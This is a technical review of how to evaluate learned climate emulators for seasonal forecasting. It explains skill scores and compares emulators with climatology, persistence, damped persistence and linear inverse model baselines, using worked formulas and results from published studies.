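# Evaluating learned climate emulators: persistence, free runs and operational forecast systems as baselines

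## Learned climate emulators, seasonal forecasts and skill scores

A learned climate emulator is a machine-learning model that reproduces how the atmosphere, the ocean or both change over time. Weather centres have traditionally done this with physical models (also called dynamical models), which solve the equations of motion, heat and moisture on a grid and approximate whatever is too small for the grid to resolve. An emulator replaces most or all of that calculation with a neural network trained on decades of past weather or on the output of a physical model. A trained emulator takes little computing power to run. In *Advancing Seasonal Prediction of Tropical Cyclone Activity*, Zhang, Rao and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 days of weather in about eight minutes on a single graphics processor.

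That speed is one reason why researchers now try emulators on seasonal forecasts, which describe the likely conditions over the next three months or so. The UK Met Office's *Machine learning model demonstrates promising seasonal forecasting capability* lists agriculture, water resources and public health among the uses. Whether such a forecast is any good depends on what it is compared with, which may be the historical average, a simple statistical rule, or a system that a weather centre runs every month, such as the Met Office's GloSea or SEAS5 from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

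### From one step to a whole season

An emulator takes as input the state of the atmosphere at one moment, meaning the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point of a global grid and at several heights. It outputs the same quantities some hours later. The program feeds that output back in as the next input and repeats the step until it reaches the date of interest. Modellers call this an autoregressive roll-out. The lead time is the time between the start of the forecast and the moment or period it describes. A run from 1 November to the end of February takes 240 steps of 12 hours.

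A network can also be trained to predict a longer-term outcome, such as the average of the coming winter, directly from today's state. Rolling a model forward step by step is the newer approach at this range. When Antonio, Strommen and Christensen (2026) tried it with GenCast in *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model*, they knew of only two earlier attempts, one with ACE2 and one with NeuralGCM.

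ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, is a network of 450 million parameters that moves the atmosphere forward six hours at a time on a 1° grid (cells about 110 km across at the equator) with eight layers. It is built to conserve dry air and moisture exactly (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024, *ACE2*). NeuralGCM is a hybrid in which a conventional solver handles the large-scale equations of motion and a neural network replaces the approximations of unresolved processes (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023, *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*). GenCast is a Google DeepMind diffusion model designed for 15-day forecasts (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023, *GenCast*). It uses the two preceding states to turn random noise, in several passes, into a plausible state 12 hours ahead, so repeated runs from the same start give different forecasts.

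Developers train these models on very short forecasts, two steps (12 hours) for ACE2 and at most five days for NeuralGCM. The models' behavior over a season therefore comes from repeating a step that nobody tuned for seasons. In about 10% of the seasonal runs that Zhang and colleagues made with the version of NeuralGCM that includes random elements, spurious small-scale waves grew until the run was useless. The version without random elements was stable in roughly 98.5% of runs.

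An emulator can run stably and still be wrong, and good performance at one lead time is weak evidence of good performance at another. In November 2026 Ai2 released a successor to ACE2 that takes daily steps and includes random elements. McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* that the spread among its weather forecast runs matched their error to within 4% from day three onwards. Over decades, however, the model's year-to-year swings in global temperature were too small.

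### Two kinds of training data, two kinds of truth

Most emulators used in seasonal work are trained on a reanalysis, usually ECMWF's ERA5. A reanalysis is a gridded reconstruction of past weather, made by running a weather model and repeatedly correcting it with station, satellite and other data from the time. This gives a complete record, even where no measurements were taken.

Other emulators learn only from a physical model. The first version of *ACE* (Watt-Meyer, Dresdner and colleagues, 2023) imitated an existing global atmospheric model with cells about 100 km wide. A physical model can simulate as many years as the computing budget allows, including under conditions that have never occurred, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide, whereas ERA5 covers only the climate that happened. For this reason, Meinshausen, Meinshausen and colleagues (2026) expect in *GCMagicc v1* that machine learning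 for climate projections will still need physical models for training data, even though weather forecasting now does well without them.

Emulators trained on reanalysis need different checks from those trained on a physical model's output. Ai2 trained one version of ACE2 on the ERA5 reanalysis and another on SHiELD, a physical model from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, and scored each against its own source. At the same grid spacing, SHiELD produces about 69% more tropical cyclones than ERA5. Each version's errors against its own source are much smaller than the gap between ERA5 and SHiELD. If Ai2 had scored the SHiELD-trained version against ERA5, the result would mostly have measured SHiELD's faults.

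When a physical model serves as the truth, modellers can also estimate the lowest error an emulator could reach. They run the physical model a second time from a slightly different start, so that the two runs differ only by chance. An emulator cannot reasonably do better than this difference, which is called the noise floor. For ten-year averages, the errors of the SHiELD-trained ACE2 were typically 1.1 to 1.5 times the floor. *ACE2-SOM* (2024), which joins an ACE2 emulator to a simplified ocean, reports errors above the floor for every variable, although the emulator beat its baseline by wide margins. An emulator of ERA5 has no second run to set its floor, because the Earth has had only one history. An emulator of a physical model can be nearly perfect by this test and still forecast the real winter badly, because it reproduces the physical model's errors.

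ERA5 is a less awkward reference for forecasting, but it is not observation. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) examines an intercomparison project in which ERA5 supplies the training data, the starting state, the ocean temperatures and the data used to evaluate the models. According to the paper's subtitle, reproducing the training record does not imply physical consistency. Some researchers use other data where the reanalysis is weak. Antonio and colleagues scored temperature and pressure against ERA5 but rainfall against a separate precipitation dataset. Zhang and colleagues counted hurricanes in an archive of observed storm tracks because reanalyses represent intense hurricanes poorly.

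Even the way data are prepared can affect an evaluation. McGibbon and colleagues ran one storm-detection program on two 1° copies of ERA5, interpolated by different methods, and found 65.4 storms a year in one and 51.0 in the other. According to *Forecast verification*, a guide by the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research (JWGFVR), the common practice of ignoring errors in the reference data is acceptable as long as they are much smaller than the forecast errors. Seasonal temperature over a well-observed continent probably meets that condition, but storm counts on a coarse grid do not.

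### Why a forecast for next winter can work at all

Weather models can't place individual storms more than about two weeks ahead, because small errors in the starting state grow. A seasonal forecast instead predicts the average conditions over a season, or the odds that the season will be warmer or wetter than usual. Those odds depend partly on things that change far more slowly than the air. The top three metres or so of the ocean have about the same heat capacity as all the air above them, so a patch of unusually warm water in November often lasts until January, heating and moistening the air in the meantime. Sea ice, snow and soil moisture conditions also carry over from one month to the next.

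The effect is largest in the tropics, where sea surface temperature strongly influences rainfall and wind. In Zhang and colleagues' NeuralGCM forecasts, agreement with observations was highest in the first month. It soon vanished outside the tropics but lasted much longer within them.

El Niño is a warming of the surface of the central and eastern equatorial Pacific that happens every few years; its cold counterpart is La Niña. El Niño shifts tropical rainfall eastwards and, by changing atmospheric circulation, changes how likely different kinds of weather are in distant regions.

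A strong El Niño is under way. The US Climate Prediction Center's 30 November update, *ENSO* (2026), put the Niño 3.4 region, the part of the Pacific that forecasters watch most closely, at 2.4 °C above normal. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's US winter outlook, *El Nino looms large over U.S. Winter Outlook* (2026), forecasts a warmer North and a wetter South and East. But according to the Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026), even a very strong event makes the typical effects more likely, "though not guaranteed".

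The North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO) is a see-saw in air pressure between the areas around Iceland and the Azores. When the pressure difference is larger than usual, stronger westerly winds bring northern Europe mild, wet winters. Cold, dry winters are more likely when the difference is small.

The NAO is harder to predict than El Niño. In *A robust empirical seasonal prediction of winter NAO and surface climate*, Wang, Ting and Kushner (2017) traced most of the predictability they found to sea ice, whose autumn anomalies persist, and attributed more indirect roles to the stratosphere and sea surface temperature. Kolstad (2025), in *Deficient ocean–atmosphere feedbacks constrain seasonal NAO prediction*, starts from a link between November sea surface temperatures and the following winter's NAO. GloSea predicts the NAO better in years when El Niño or La Niña is active, according to *Seasonal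 predictions of the Winter North Atlantic oscillation* (2026).

An emulator can exploit these slow influences only if they are among its inputs. GenCast receives sea surface temperature but not sea ice or soil moisture. When Antonio and colleagues gave it observed sea surface temperatures, it still had low skill over much of the land, which they attributed to the missing information about the land surface. ACE2, NeuralGCM and GenCast also do not compute the ocean themselves, so a real forecast requires an assumption about future sea surface temperatures. The usual assumption is that the anomaly on the starting day persists on top of the normal seasonal cycle. Newer systems such as SamudrACE avoid this assumption by coupling an emulated atmosphere to an emulated ocean.

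### Measuring error and skill

Forecasters mostly score anomalies, which are departures from the normal value for a given place and time of year. If a city's January temperature is normally 5 °C and this January averaged 7 °C, the anomaly is +2 °C. Forecasters use anomalies because raw values rise and fall with the seasons, so almost any forecast correlates well with them, even one based only on the fact that July is warmer than January (ECMWF user guide, 2015).

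Each year provides only one winter for testing a seasonal forecast system, so researchers use hindcasts, which are forecasts produced now for past dates with only the information that would have been available then. That condition is hard to meet in full with a learned model. Antonio and colleagues started GenCast on 1 November of each year from 1994 to 2024, but its training data ran to 2018, so most of the test years lay inside the training period. They argue that the test is still fair because the model was never trained on its own output from months into a run, and they found no obvious drop in quality after 2018. That is reasonable evidence, though six winters is a small sample for detecting a modest drop.

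The plainest measure is the root-mean-square error. For forecasts $f_i$ and observations $o_i$ over $n$ cases it is

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2}.$$

Root-mean-square error has the same units as the quantity being forecast, and a perfect forecast scores zero. It favours smooth forecasts, because the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the possible outcomes, which is smoother than any real winter. Emulators trained on squared error also produce output that is too smooth. At the finest scales, the original ACE2 kept only 36% of ERA5's rainfall variance, while its successor, which McGibbon and colleagues trained with a probabilistic score, kept 86%.

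The anomaly correlation measures whether forecast and observed anomalies go up and down together. Writing $f'_i$ and $o'_i$ for the anomalies, it is in its simplest form

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{\sum f'_i\, o'_i}{\sqrt{\sum f_i'^2 \;\sum o_i'^2}},$$

and runs from −1 to +1. In weather forecasting the sum usually goes over the points of a map on one day, and ECMWF treats 0.6 as the value under which the placing of weather systems on the map stops being useful. In seasonal forecasting it usually goes over the years at one place, so the 0.6 rule does not carry over.

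Neither number says whether the forecast was worth making. For that one needs skill, which is accuracy relative to a stated reference forecast:

$$S = 1 - \frac{E}{E_{\mathrm{ref}}}.$$

Here $E$ is the error of the forecast and $E_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the error of the reference over the same cases. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast with the same error as the reference has a skill of 0, and a worse forecast has a negative skill with no lower limit.

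In an example with invented numbers, an emulator forecasts the winter temperature anomaly of a patch of sea in each of four years. One reference forecast is climatology, which assumes the historical average and therefore an anomaly of zero. The other is persistence, which assumes that November's anomaly will stay unchanged.

| Winter (invented data, °C) | Observed | Emulator | Climatology | Persistence |
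|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.0 | +2.0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 3 | +2.0 | +3.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| 4 | −2.0 | −2.5 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.875 | 2.5 | 0.4375 |

With the mean squared error as $E$, the emulator's skill is 1 − 0.875/2.5 = 0.65 against climatology and 1 − 0.875/0.4375 = −1 against persistence, although the forecasts and their error are the same in both calculations. With the root-mean-square error, the two values would be 0.41 and −0.41, so anyone publishing a skill score also needs to state which error measure they used.

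The emulator's values are exactly one and a half times the observed ones plus half a degree, so the correlation between the two series, computed after subtracting each one's own mean, is 1.00. Persistence has a correlation of 0.93 but half the squared error. Correlation does not measure errors in amplitude or in the mean. The documentation of climpred, a software package for scoring climate predictions, gives a formula that accounts for both. Skill against climatology, in terms of squared error, equals the squared correlation minus one term for wrong amplitude and another for a wrong mean. For the emulator, that is 1 − 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.65. Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, concluded that the squared anomaly correlation measures potential skill, the skill a forecast would have if its biases were corrected first.

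Seasonal forecasters routinely make part of that correction. Antonio and colleagues, for instance, measured each system's anomalies from its own 30-year average, which removes a constant offset before scoring but leaves the amplitude error.

Many seasonal forecasts are given as probabilities, for example a 50% chance of a warm winter, 30% of a near-normal one and 20% of a cold one, where each category covers a third of past winters. The ranked probability score adds up the forecast probabilities cumulatively across the ordered categories, does the same for the outcome, and sums the squared differences between the two. A forecast that favored "warm" therefore scores worse if the winter turns out cold than if it turns out near normal. The ranked probability skill score compares this score with that of a reference forecast, usually one that gives each category a one-third chance. It does not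 directly show whether events given a 50% chance happen half the time, which forecasters check with a reliability diagram.

Published results, like the invented ones, depend on the reference forecast, so the reference is the first thing to check in any claim of skill. *HClimRep-Ocean* (2026), an emulator of the global ocean, beats persistence and climatology at all but the shortest lead times. For surface temperature, however, it does not beat damped persistence, in which the starting anomaly shrinks towards zero at the rate seen in past data.

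Evaluating a forecast also requires knowing what information it used. A run that receives the sea temperatures observed during the target winter shows how well the emulated atmosphere responds to the ocean, but no forecaster could have issued it in November, when those temperatures were still unknown.

Studies also differ in how many cases they score. Zhang and colleagues used 34 hurricane seasons, and Antonio and colleagues about 30 winters. The ocean scores of *HClimRep-Ocean* average 329 forecasts, but these started on successive days of a single year, so neighbouring forecasts are nearly duplicates.

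## Empirical baselines: climatology, persistence and linear statistical models

An empirical baseline is a forecast made from past observations alone, without simulating the atmosphere or the ocean. The weakest baselines need only an average or today's reading, while the stronger ones need a regression that a laptop can fit in seconds. The errors of the simplest three can be calculated from two numbers, so one can work out on paper how much better an emulator looks when it is compared with a weak baseline.

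### Three baselines and their errors

For a given place and lead time $\tau$, let $x_0$ be the anomaly on the starting day and $x_\tau$ the anomaly at lead time $\tau$, and suppose that both have mean zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$. The correlation $\rho$ between them, called the lag correlation, measures how strongly the anomaly persists. It is close to 1 for sea temperature a day ahead and close to 0 for air temperature over most land a month ahead.

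Climatology always forecasts an anomaly of zero, so its mean squared error is simply $\sigma^2$. Persistence forecasts $x_0$, and its error is

$$E\big[(x_\tau - x_0)^2\big] = \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

Persisting today's anomaly gives a mean squared error of $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the autocorrelation of the anomalies at the forecast lead time. When $\rho$ is below 0.5, this is larger than $\sigma^2$, the error from forecasting zero anomaly.

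Damped persistence forecasts $a\,x_0$, the initial anomaly multiplied by a damping factor $a$. Its mean squared error is $\sigma^2(1 - 2a\rho + a^2)$, which is smallest at $a = \rho$, where it equals $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$. Climatology is the case $a = 0$ and persistence is the case $a = 1$, so damped persistence with $a = \rho$ can't do worse than either. Its error is lower than that of plain persistence by $\sigma^2(1-\rho)^2$.

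| Lag correlation ρ | Climatology | Persistence | Damped persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.91 |

The table gives mean squared errors in units of $\sigma^2$. Suppose that at $\rho = 0.8$ an emulator has an error of $0.38\sigma^2$. Its skill is positive against both climatology (0.62) and persistence (0.05), but its error is about 6% larger than that of damped persistence. The choice of baseline matters even more at $\rho = 0.3$, where a model that forecasts zero everywhere would have a 29% lower error than persistence.

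The formulas agree reasonably well with real data. *Too Rare to Learn* (2026), which tests an ocean emulator for the Bay of Bengal, adds climatology and damped persistence to check that plain persistence was a fair baseline. The fitted damping factor for one day ahead is $\rho = 0.97$, for which the formulas predict that the root-mean-square error of climatology is 4.1 times that of persistence and that damping improves persistence by a little under 1%. The measured values are 3.8 times and 1.0%. Damping the baseline makes little difference at a lead of one day but a large difference at three months.

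*SciExam for ENSO* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build models of El Niño, gives a model a score of zero if it fails to improve on persistence over leads of 1 to 12 months. The stated reason is that an improvement requires the model to capture how anomalies grow, decay and reverse, but shrinking the persistence forecast toward climatology is enough. *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (2026), a paper about a program interpreter that uses El Niño as a test case, gives the correlations of persistence for the Niño 3.4 index as 0.86, 0.54, 0.20 and −0.08 at 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. With those values, the formulas give damped persistence a score of about 0.21 on the same kind of scale, averaged over the four leads, so an agent that scores 0.2 may have discovered only that anomalies fade.

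The strength of damped persistence as a baseline depends on how its damping factors are fitted and on the resolution of its data. The equal-variance assumption fails for El Niño, whose anomalies are largest around the turn of the year. When the variance changes between start and target, the best factor is the slope of a regression of the later anomaly on the earlier one, so a careful forecaster fits a separate factor for each starting month and lead. The baseline should also use data at least as fine as the emulator's. *Uncertainty-permitting machine learning reveals sources of dynamic sea level predictability* (2025) uses sea level on a 1° grid for damped persistence and inputs on a 5° grid for its neural networks, which if anything favours the baseline.

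Climatology also has a weak form, the average of past years, and a strong form, the whole set of past years treated as an ensemble. Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Distillation*, scored both with the continuous ranked probability score, which equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single value. In one experiment they treated a long emulator run as the real world and forecast its land temperatures four weeks ahead. Their neural network scored 1.18 K, against 1.70 K for the average of 20 past years and 1.16 K for the same 20 years as an ensemble. The network's score was therefore 31% better than one climatology's and slightly worse than the other's, although both climatologies used the same data.

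### Why correlation cannot separate plain from damped persistence

For a forecast with no overall bias, the earlier split of skill into a correlation term and an amplitude term reduces to one identity. If $r$ is the forecast's correlation with the observations and $s$ is the ratio of its standard deviation to theirs, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\sigma^2} = 1 - 2rs + s^2 .$$

Plain and damped persistence both have $r = \rho$, but $s = 1$ for plain persistence and $s = \rho$ for damped persistence. The correlations are equal because multiplying every forecast by the same positive number does not change the correlation. At $\rho = 0.6$, both forecasts have an anomaly correlation of 0.6, but their squared errors are $0.80\sigma^2$ and $0.64\sigma^2$ respectively. The two forecasts appear as a single line on a chart of correlation against lead time, the most common chart in El Niño forecasting.

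This holds at one place, for one lead and one starting season. If an evaluator pools places with long and short memory into a single correlation, the two curves separate somewhat because the damping factors differ from place to place.

The identity also implies that a forecast stops beating climatology when $r$ falls to $s/2$. This threshold is a correlation of 0.5 for a forecast with full-sized anomalies and lower for one with weaker anomalies. *HClimRep-Ocean* tests this in a single 180-day run of its emulator. The emulator's surface current anomalies were too weak, so its current forecasts beat climatology until their correlation fell to about 0.35. The forecast for each of the four surface quantities tracked fell behind climatology within three days of the time the threshold predicted.

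For a given correlation, the error is smallest when $s = r$. Developers can therefore shrink an emulator's anomalies after the fact, much as weather centres correct the average errors of physical forecasts. This may greatly reduce the error of an emulator with a good correlation and oversized anomalies. If the emulator's correlation is lower than $\rho$, the correction still reduces its error, but the error remains larger than that of damped persistence.

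### Hasselmann's model and an ocean emulator without weather

Damped persistence has a physical justification as well as a statistical one. In 1976 Klaus Hasselmann proposed that the upper ocean responds to the weather much as a heavy object responds to random knocks. Passing storms and calm spells heat and cool it at random, and each anomaly then drains away in proportion to its size:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\lambda x + \text{noise}.$$

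In this model the lag correlation is $\rho(\tau) = e^{-\lambda\tau}$. The future noise has zero mean and is unpredictable far ahead, so the best forecast is damped persistence, the starting anomaly times $e^{-\lambda\tau}$. With a decay time $1/\lambda$ of 30 days, plain persistence becomes worse than climatology after about 21 days.

Where Hasselmann's equation describes the ocean well, an ocean emulator that receives no information about the coming weather can at best equal damped persistence. *HClimRep-Ocean*, published in September 2026, tests this almost directly. The emulator was trained on 209 years of simulation from a coupled physical model, AWI-CM3, and received the state of the atmosphere only at the start of each forecast. Its developers ran it for 30 days from each of 329 dates in a further year of the same simulation and scored it against the simulated ocean. Greenhouse gases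 were constant throughout, so there was almost no warming trend to inflate the forecasts' scores.

The baseline has a deliberate unfair advantage, because its decay time was chosen to minimise its error over the test year itself. For temperature, the best decay time was 30 days, the longest tried, so a longer one might have done better still.

| Root-mean-square error | Lead | Emulator | Damped persistence |
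|---|---|---|---|
| Sea surface temperature (°C) | 15 days | 0.613 | 0.532 |
| Sea surface temperature (°C) | 30 days | 0.697 | 0.598 |
| Surface salinity (practical salinity units) | 15 days | 0.252 | 0.222 |
| Surface salinity (practical salinity units) | 30 days | 0.311 | 0.263 |
| Sea surface height (m) | 15 days | 0.0454 | 0.0457 |
| Sea surface height (m) | 30 days | 0.050 | 0.047 |

The emulator underperformed on temperature and salinity by 14 to 18% at every lead time, and was about even on sea surface height for the first two weeks. It outperformed every reference on currents. Near the surface, its current error was 18% lower than that of damped persistence at 15 days and 11% lower at 30 days. At a depth of 95 m, it was 48% lower at 15 days and 31% lower at 30 days.

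The developers explain the split with Hasselmann's model. Weather drives surface temperature and salinity, and once the emulator no longer has information about the weather, its anomalies can only decay. Currents arise largely from the ocean's own dynamics, in which pressure differences and the Earth's rotation balance each other. Current anomalies lose their correlation within days, so damped persistence can predict little of them. Its fitted factor for surface currents drops from 0.69 after one day to 0.13 within a fortnight. A model that has learned how eddies and currents move can improve on that baseline.

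That explains why the emulator could not beat damped persistence on temperature, but not why it did 15% worse, since a network that had learned the expected decay would have matched it. The developers attribute the difference to error that builds up as the emulator steps forward day by day, and the correlations support this explanation. The emulator's anomaly correlation for surface temperature was 0.52 at 15 days and 0.33 at 30 days, while the fitted damping factor, an estimate of $\rho$, was 0.60 and 0.43. The starting anomaly therefore predicted the pattern two weeks later better than the emulator did, and rescaling the emulator's forecast would not have made it as accurate as damped persistence.

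The same experiment shows how much a weak baseline can inflate skill. The emulator's skill for surface temperature relative to persistence was 0.30 at 15 days and 0.50 at 30 days. But that persistence forecast froze the whole ocean state, including the seasonal cycle, instead of holding only the anomaly constant and letting the seasonal cycle continue. The published skills imply that the frozen ocean had errors of roughly 0.9 °C and 1.4 °C. Applying the formulas above to the errors and damping factors of damped persistence gives errors of about 0.6 °C and 0.7 °C for a persisted anomaly. This calculation is rough because it treats the global average like a single place, but it suggests that the emulator was about level with anomaly persistence at 15 days and barely ahead at 30. The frozen ocean may also help to explain why the emulator's gain over persistence was largest for forecasts that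 started in local autumn. The developers point to the deepening of the ocean's mixed layer in autumn, but a frozen field also misses the normal seasonal cooling.

Temperature anomalies at 450 m last for months, and the emulator's skill against persistence at that depth was −0.65 at 15 days. For salinity at the same depth it was −4.7, and the developers advise against using the emulator to carry deep salinity forward in time.

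They also trained a second version on an ocean reanalysis and entered it in OceanBench, which compares ocean forecasts up to ten days ahead. It had the lowest error against the reanalysis for most variables and depths among six systems, four of them learned models from other groups. Surface temperature was again the exception, with an error of 0.64 °C at day ten against 0.61 °C for the best system. The published surface scores include no empirical baseline, so they don't show whether any of the six systems would beat damped persistence.

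Most ocean emulators are still compared only with persistence, which is easy to beat. In *Skillful Global Ocean Emulation and the Role of Correlation-Aware Loss*, Agarwal, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an emulator from 292 starting dates in 2022 and found lower errors than persistence for every variable and depth over ten days. Persistence, which they describe as a static ocean, was their only baseline. Their emulator also received the actual atmospheric conditions of the target days. The paper's main aim was to compare two ways of training the same network, and persistence is not relevant to that comparison. But beating persistence is weak evidence of forecasting skill, particularly for currents, because persistence is a poor forecast of anything that decorrelates within days.

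### Linear inverse models

A linear inverse model extends damped persistence from one number to several, which together describe the state of a region, and lets each number influence the future of all the others. Forecasters usually obtain these numbers by breaking maps of past anomalies into a few dominant patterns, called empirical orthogonal functions, and recording how strongly each pattern is present. *Learning Climate Variability from Scarce Data with Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, uses a linear inverse model that describes tropical Pacific surface temperature, on a grid of more than a thousand points, with ten numbers.

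Write these numbers as a vector $\mathbf{x}(t)$. From the past record the forecaster computes two matrices,

$$\mathbf{C}(0) = \big\langle \mathbf{x}(t)\,\mathbf{x}(t)^{\mathsf T} \big\rangle, \qquad \mathbf{C}(\tau) = \big\langle \mathbf{x}(t+\tau)\,\mathbf{x}(t)^{\mathsf T} \big\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over all past dates. The first records how the patterns vary together at one moment, and the second how each pattern relates to the others a time $\tau$ later. The forecast is then

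$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}(t+\tau) = \mathbf{G}(\tau)\,\mathbf{x}(t), \qquad \mathbf{G}(\tau) = \mathbf{C}(\tau)\,\mathbf{C}(0)^{-1}.$$

This is an ordinary least-squares regression of the future state on the present one. If the vector has one component, $\mathbf{C}(\tau)$ is $\rho\sigma^2$, $\mathbf{C}(0)$ is $\sigma^2$ and $\mathbf{G}$ is $\rho$, so the forecast reduces to damped persistence. If the dynamics are linear with random forcing, as in the multivariate form of Hasselmann's equation, applying $\mathbf{G}$ twice gives the forecast at twice the lead.

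El Niño shows what the extra components are good for. Before an El Niño, warm water builds up below the surface along the equator, and the event then drains it away. Theorists call this the recharge oscillator. Let $T$ be the surface temperature anomaly and $h$ the anomaly of warm water below, both scaled to a variance of 1 and uncorrelated at any one moment. Suppose that past data gave this matrix for a lead of six months (the numbers are invented):

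$$\mathbf{G} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

When the surface is normal, $T = 0$, and the store of warm water is large, $h = 1$, damped persistence forecasts $T = 0$ at every lead time because it uses only $T$. The linear inverse model forecasts $T = 0.5$ after six months, and applying its matrix a second time gives 0.6 after twelve. Averaged over many forecasts, its squared error for $T$ at six months is $1 - 0.6^2 - 0.5^2 = 0.39$, against 0.64 for damped persistence. At twelve months its error is 0.63, against 0.99.

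Results on real data are similar. *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* reports that a fitted linear inverse model reached correlations of 0.90, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.51 for the Niño 3.4 index at 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, on data not used in the fit. The model is slightly better than persistence at three months and much better at twelve, when persistence has no correlation left.

A linear inverse model with $K$ numbers in its state has a matrix with $K^2$ entries, and a few decades of data are not enough to estimate many of them reliably. The model also treats warm and cold events as symmetric, although real ones are skewed. Its advantage depends on the phenomenon. *Stochastic thermodynamics and predictability of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2026) compares a linear inverse model with hindcasts from a physical model for the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a region of heavy tropical rain that travels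 eastwards over several weeks. The linear model, which has only three parameters, was generally less accurate, but it predicted the position of the rain better for up to about 20 days because physical models tend to move the rain too slowly.

### Learned forecasts against linear models

Published skill curves for El Niño forecasts are hard to compare because they come from different years and different training data. *LatENSO v1.0* (Panahi and Bracco, 2026) compares learned and simple forecasts on unusually equal terms. Panahi and Bracco refitted every competing model on the same monthly data from 1981 to 2024. They held out four periods of about eleven years in turn, removed two years of data on either side of each, and scored all systems on the same 394 forecasts of up to 18 months.

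Their own neural network compresses thirteen ocean and atmosphere maps of the tropical Pacific into 32 numbers, which they use in two systems. One adds a learned correction to a regression on four observed predictors. The other feeds two combinations of the 32 numbers into XRO, a published extension of the recharge oscillator. XRO is closely related to the linear inverse model. Its coefficients are also fitted by least squares, but they vary with the season, and its temperature equation has two extra quadratic terms. The original XRO also uses conditions in the Indian and Atlantic Oceans.

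| System | Mean correlation, months 1–18 | Skill against climatology (squared error) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.198 | −0.61 |
| Regression on four predictors | 0.565 | 0.342 |
| Regression plus learned correction | 0.619 | 0.408 |
| Recharge oscillator with seasonal coefficients | 0.631 | 0.422 |
| XRO with learned numbers | 0.673 | 0.469 |
| Original XRO | 0.685 | 0.472 |
| Deep echo-state network | 0.667 | 0.347 |

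Panahi and Bracco's first system improves correlation by 0.42 over persistence, but a four-predictor regression achieves most of that gain. The learned correction adds 0.054 to the regression's correlation (95% interval 0.003 to 0.104), and the result is still indistinguishable from that of a two-variable recharge oscillator. Panahi and Bracco also estimate that about 40% of the correction's gain would come from letting the regression coefficients change with the season. Their second system, which adds the learned numbers to XRO, is more accurate than the first, but the evidence that the numbers helped is slightly weaker. Its correlation is 0.019 higher than that of an XRO restricted to the tropical Pacific, with an interval that just includes zero. These comparisons favour the learned systems in one respect, because the compressing network was trained on the full record, including the years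 held out for testing, although it never saw a forecast target.

The last row illustrates the warning about correlation. *Long-term prediction of ENSO with physics-guided Deep Echo State Networks* (2026) reports that its model, a kind of recurrent neural network, has skill that "matches or exceeds both dynamical and deep learning approaches". On identical data, the echo-state network's correlation was almost the same as that of XRO with learned numbers, but its squared-error skill was 0.12 lower because its forecast anomalies were too large. At 18 months, a forecast difference of 1 °C corresponded on average to an observed difference of only 0.35 °C, compared with almost exactly 1 °C for XRO. Simply shrinking the network's forecast anomalies would probably recover much of the lost skill, which is a reason to publish both scores.

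Land temperatures four weeks ahead are harder to forecast. Martin and colleagues used DLESyM, an emulator of the coupled atmosphere and ocean, to simulate about 15,000 years of weather. They trained a diffusion network with 149 million parameters on most of these years to forecast the average of days 25 to 31 in a single step, then fine-tuned it on ERA5. They also trained a linear inverse model on the simulated weather. They compared both models with the ECMWF ensemble over 2018–2022, using the ensemble form of climatology, which is the stronger one, as the reference.

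| Improvement over climatology, week 4 temperature | Land | Ocean |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | −0.7% | +10.9% |
| Diffusion network | −2.9% | +6.1% |
| Linear inverse model, ERA5 only | +2.2% | +2.8% |
| Linear inverse model, ERA5 and emulated years | +2.5% | +7.4% |
| Damped persistence | −9.5% | −4.3% |

The linear model beat the diffusion network over both land and ocean. Over land, none of the first four differences from climatology was statistically significant, which suggests that no system had much skill there at four weeks, although both linear models were significantly better than climatology over tropical land. Over the ocean, ECMWF's system was clearly best.

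The emulator did help Martin and colleagues estimate a larger matrix. With ERA5 alone, they could use only 50 patterns before the matrix began to fit noise. With the emulated years as a guide, they could use 350, and the gain over the ocean rose from 2.8% to 7.4%.

In the bottom row, damped persistence does worse than climatology. This is possible because damped persistence is guaranteed to match or beat climatology only on squared error in the data used to fit it. Martin and colleagues fitted the damping on earlier years and scored probabilities in later ones, so damped persistence could have lost its advantage if the best damping factor had changed or the forecast spread was too wide or too narrow. Their claim that every method beats damped persistence is therefore weaker than a claim that every method beats climatology.

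Simple regressions also do well in less elaborate settings. In *Diving Deep* (2025), an attempt to forecast sea surface temperature anomalies, global neural networks did not beat persistence, and the developers turned to a regularised linear regression on the last twelve months at each point and its eight neighbours. They had no time to try more advanced networks properly, so the result is better evidence of how hard persistence is to beat in a quick project than of what networks can do.

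### A warming trend as a source of skill

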